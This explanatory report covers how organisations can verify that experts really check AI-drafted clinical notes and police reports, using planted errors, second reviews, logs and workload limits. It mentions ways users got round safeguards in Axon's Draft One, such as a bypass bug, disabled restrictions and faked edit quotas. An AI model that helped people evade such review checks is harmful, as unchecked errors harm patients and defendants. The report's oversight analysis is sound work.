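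Some overlap is natural, because some gaps are harder for any checker to find. Both methods almost always failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. But they also used similar models and the same strategy of listing facts, which may have added to the overlap.

A checking model can miss an error for the same reason the drafting model made it. If a model writes that a patient's symptoms affect her sleep because such symptoms usually do, a checker with similar training may find the sentence plausible too. Using a model from another company may help with errors like this, but not if both models depend on the same faulty source. If speech recognition turns a dose of "fifteen" into "fifty", the note will match the transcript, and a checker that has only the transcript will approve the wrong dose.

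Shared mistakes can also distort tests of a checker. CARE sets its threshold for marking sentences so that at most 15% of documents should contain an unsupported sentence it hasn't marked. Bedi and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answer key used to set that threshold. When the key contained the same mistakes as the checker, the actual rate rose to 27% for one hospital's discharge summaries. A hospital that uses one AI to grade another could likewise underestimate how many errors get through.

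Experts can miss the same errors as an AI checker because they read less carefully wherever it finds nothing. Suppose the checker catches only 25 of 100 errors, roughly what the separate checks achieved for missing content. An expert who catches 60% of errors alone would leave 40. If she still caught 60% of the 75 errors the checker missed, only 30 would remain. But if she read the unflagged text less carefully and caught only 30% of those errors, about 53 would remain, more than the 40 she would leave without the checker. Hiding the checker's results until she has finished her own review would avoid this, but she would then have to go back to the draft.

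## How can an organisation tell real checking from rubber-stamping?

A signature looks the same whether or not the expert checked the draft, so an organisation has to measure how many errors its experts catch. The best-tested way to do this in live work comes from airports, where software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. At one European airport, screeners who spotted more of these fake weapons were also better at catching testers who tried to smuggle in real ones.

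There seems to be no equivalent study of experts who edit AI drafts in their daily work. Most organisations can already see how long an expert had a draft open and how much of it she changed. They can use these records to detect some rubber-stamping, but not to confirm that anyone looked for errors.

### What regulators and courts require

Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which dealt with them directly. In those 13, the AI's text is provisional until a clinician approves it, and the clinician's check is the main safeguard, but the documents differ on what the check involves. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner also wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure. In a leaflet,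 one English hospital trust just promises patients that clinicians will always review the notes.

Few of these documents state how long a review should take. Atiku also found that professional standards don't specify whether to compare the note with memory, the transcript or the recording. A doctor who skims a note and a doctor who replays the consultation could therefore both claim to have verified it. (Atiku coded the documents alone, and the study doesn't cover what clinics do in practice.)

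Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, which the Act calls automation bias, and override them. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but they were postponed by an amendment that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Many drafting tools will fall outside the high-risk category, and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate for those inside it.

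In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI likewise makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case has little defence under either standard, because she could have looked it up in a minute. A reasonable check for an argument missing from the draft is much harder to define.

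### Is the duty fair?

Holding the signer responsible has advantages. Patients who find a mistake in their records know whom to ask. The doctor was in the room, so she can recognise errors that the vendor or a hospital manager could not. She would have less reason to read the draft if the vendor carried all the responsibility.

Critics object that an organisation can make someone responsible for a task without making the task possible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Atiku argues that if clinicians lack time and support for review, calling the text a draft may mainly make them answer for errors the system helped create.

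The few direct measurements strongly support the critics. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught at most about a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not improve their accuracy. But removing the duty to check would leave no one responsible for reading the drafts. It would be fairer to keep the duty and expect any organisation that relies on an expert's signature to show that its experts can find errors in the time it gives them.

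### Planted threats at the airport

Real bombs are so rare in hand luggage that counting the ones a screener finds is almost useless for measuring her skill. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the software immediately shows her whether it was planted. It also records every hit and miss.

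Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years. The software had planted an item in 2.9% of bags. The researchers calculated how many tests it takes before a score reflects skill more than luck. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests per screener, depending on the half-year.

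They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which testers tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of these items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted items had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted items can distinguish better screeners from worse ones. However, screeners found a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

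One reason may be that some planted items look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. But the effect was small, as they estimate that without these badly aligned items, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%.

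Screeners may also come to recognise the images. In the study by Buser and colleagues, the average score rose over the four years. Most screeners were then close to the maximum, so the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues can't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same weapons too often.

An organisation that planted errors in AI drafts would collect results much more slowly than an airport does. A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would need about 167 working days to complete 100 tests, so planted errors are better suited to measuring a department than a single doctor.

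Planted errors also change the catch rate they are meant to measure. If 1% of drafts contain a real serious error, planting errors in another 3% makes errors about four times as common, which will probably raise the catch rate. Buser and colleagues describe another danger at airports, where a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software tells her it contains no planted item. A doctor used to such tests could likewise dismiss a strange dose once she learns that nobody planted it.

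### Squirrels in police reports

At least one AI drafting tool has an option to plant errors. Axon's Draft One turns the audio from a police body camera into a draft report. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting that inserts "obvious errors", such as a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Officers can't submit the report or copy the draft until they have removed the errors.

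This setting tests little more than whether an officer has looked at the page. An officer can spot a squirrel without remembering anything about the incident, and could easily delete it while missing that the draft names the wrong person as the attacker. The setting also doesn't produce a catch rate, because every report that gets through has had its squirrels removed and the audit events listed in the guide don't include failed submissions.

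Many police departments don't seem to want even this test. Axon's chief executive said most agencies wouldn't use it, as quoted in the American Civil Liberties Union paper *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024).

Planted errors would be more informative if they resembled the AI's own. The software could swap two speakers, change "did not" to "did", or delete a witness's statement. These errors would also do more damage if they stayed in the report.

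### Keeping planted errors out of the record

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who found a planted weapon had to inspect the same image again without it. Draft One adds its absurd sentences only after the officer has accepted the AI's draft, so the stored copy of that draft doesn't contain them. The software then blocks submission until the officer removes them.

Safeguards against unread reports can fail. The digital-rights group EFF reported in 2025 that a bug had let officers bypass those in Draft One at least three times. EFF doesn't report that any planted sentence ended up in a police record, but the case is a good reason not to rely on a single safeguard.

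A hospital that plants realistic errors in drafts could store each clean draft separately, with a list of every planted change. When the doctor signs, the software would hold the note, show her any planted errors she missed, and restore the original text. She would then need to read the whole note again, because a false test result might have led her to change the treatment plan. A person would have to judge some of the results, since a doctor may restore a deleted fact in her own words. Such tests are poorly suited to urgent messages and to orders that take effect before anyone signs them.

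A safer option is to plant errors in copies of old drafts and mix them into the normal queue. Evans and colleagues tested radiologists this way during ordinary work, using old mammograms. The method could also work for code review or translation, but not for a doctor's own notes, because the doctor would know she had never seen the patient.

### What 30 out of 50 means

Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors in notes by ten doctors, who correct 30 of them. The catch rate is 60%, but another 50 errors might well give a different result. Statisticians often calculate the uncertainty with the Wilson interval:

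(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the catch rate (0.6), *n* is the number of planted errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 46% to 72%. If the doctors caught only 25 of 50 in the next quarter, the drop could easily be due to chance. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The figures for individual doctors would be almost useless. If each doctor received five of the errors, one who caught three would have a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 88% for their catch rate, which is too wide to justify withholding a bonus.

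The hospital should also count each kind of error separately. If 25 of the planted errors were wrong content and 25 were missing content, the doctors might have caught 21 of the first kind and nine of the second. The overall rate of 60% would not show that they caught 84% of the wrong content but only 36% of the missing content.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain, a method that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose the doctors also corrected 12 real errors in the same notes. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 60% of the total, so the notes had about 20 real errors and about eight remain. The airport results suggest that real errors may be harder to find, in which case more than eight remain.

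### Second reviews and comparison with the source

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A second expert can find others by reviewing a random sample of signed work. American federal rules require this kind of check in laboratories that screen cervical smears. Someone must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that the first screener called negative, including some chosen at random, before the laboratory reports those results.

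Second review is slow and needs large samples. Reviewing 100 notes at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. If 2% of signed notes contain a serious error, a sample of 100 will contain two on average, but has a 13% chance of containing none. Even if the reviewer misses nothing and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Experts who know in advance which documents will be reviewed can check only those carefully, so the organisation should draw the sample after sign-off. Colleagues who review each other's work may also be too lenient. Hiding names helps, although people in a small department recognise each other's style. A second reader who sees only the finished note will have the same trouble noticing missing content as the first.

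The most informative audit compares both the unedited draft and the signed version with the source, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictated notes. This measures the share of real errors that the editor caught. But it is the slowest method, and it can't detect anything missing from the source, such as a swelling that the doctor felt but never mentioned aloud.

The source a reviewer checks the draft against also matters, because a transcript can contain errors. In Draft One, officers in a new user role can by default read transcripts and generate drafts, but they can't play the recordings until an administrator allows it, so they can't check a doubtful word by listening to it.

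These audits are possible only if the organisation keeps the unedited drafts. When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, the software did not store them. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon now lets customers keep the original draft, but the option is off by default. A department that switched it on would have the recording, the draft and the final report, a combination that most studies of AI-written clinical notes lacked.

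Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes how the company compares drafts with the reports officers submit, after a language model removes personal information. The comparison is meant to make the drafts more accurate, so it doesn't measure what officers missed.

### Time and edit logs

Logs of how long each draft was open are cheap and cover every document. They are most useful for proving that someone did not read a draft. Draft One's standard drafts have 300 to 500 words, and a 400-word draft takes 100 seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. An officer who had it open for 15 seconds before signing can't have read it all. A long time is much weaker evidence that the officer did read it, and officers who learn that a supervisor looks at these times can leave the window open.

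A minimum amount of editing is just as easy to fake. Axon lets departments require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. Deleting the planted absurdities doesn't count towards this, but moving words does, so an officer could meet the 10% minimum on a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word paragraph.

Such a rule also forces people to rewrite good drafts. At least half of the AI notes in the Davis pilot would have failed a 10% requirement, although physicians found serious errors in only about one in twenty of the drafts they rated.

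Logs are better used to decide where to look more closely. An auditor could start with documents that someone signed faster than they could have read them, or with an expert who suddenly stopped making edits. This only works if the logs are detailed enough. According to EFF's guide to requesting police records, Draft One's logs covered only three kinds of event: an officer asking for a draft, an officer signing the acknowledgement, and a change of settings. None of these shows how much the officer checked the draft before signing.

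### Limits on workload

An organisation should limit each expert's workload to the number of drafts she has time to check properly. If a senior radiologist needs three minutes to check each report and its image, 100 reports will take her five hours. If she has only two hours, her limit should be 40 reports.

Choosing *t* is the hard part. Average editing times are a poor guide because they include drafts that people rubber-stamped. An organisation could instead give experts drafts with planted errors at several workloads, and set the limit at the highest workload where the catch rate is still acceptable. None of the studies of AI drafts has tested this.

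Under the rules for cervical smears, nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener based on their performance, and reassess it at least every six months. A similar limit for drafts would have to account for length, or a 12-page discharge summary would count the same as a two-line letter.

Session length also matters. At the airport studied by Buser and colleagues, screeners usually moved to a different position after about 20 minutes. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) cites a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. These figures can't be applied directly to reading text, but they are a reason not to save up a day's drafts for one long evening session.

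### Full review, sampled review or no AI draft

Checking every draft is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error, and experts catch 60% of these errors when they spend three minutes on each draft. Reviewing 1,000 drafts then takes 50 hours and catches six errors, which is about eight hours per error. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing an opioid overdose, but too much for correcting the minutes of an internal meeting.

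The other consideration is whether an expert can realistically find the error. Together, the two suggest a rough policy.

| | Errors are easy to check | Errors are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Sampled review, as for meeting minutes | Sampled review against the source, as for background research |
| **Serious harm** | Full review, as for citations in a brief | No AI draft, as for an officer's account of a shooting |

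When an organisation reviews only a sample of drafts, most go out unread, so nobody should sign those as if they had checked them. The organisation should take responsibility for them and label them as AI-written. Where a regulator requires a clinician to verify each clinical note, a sampled audit can only supplement the clinician's own review.

Police shootings are a special case because the officer's memory is evidence. Stanley argues that officers should give their account before they see any video, since later information can alter what they remember. Reading an AI draft based on the recording could also alter their memory, and no later check would recover the original. Stanley suggests that officers could instead record a spoken account for software to transcribe. In less extreme cases, an expert could write down her main judgements before opening the draft.

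Organisations also have to stick to the limits they set. By default, Draft One doesn't work for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest. But Stanley quotes Axon executives saying that departments were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most were using the software for all incidents. An officer can also get round a restriction by changing the incident type and trying again, although the audit log records this.

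The seriousness of the charge is an imperfect guide to how much harm an error can do. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allows AI drafts only for incidents without a criminal charge. EFF obtained some of these reports, and many were about mental health or domestic disputes, where a false statement could still do a lot of damage. In minor cases, as Stanley points out, the police report is also often the only account besides the defendant's, so there may be no other evidence to expose an error.

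A review policy that works for one version of the software may not work for the next. One English testing centre, whose report Atiku analysed, found errors in the summaries of every scribe it tested and noticed that accuracy changed when suppliers updated their products. After a major update, an organisation that relies on sampled review could return to checking every draft until it has measured the new error rate.
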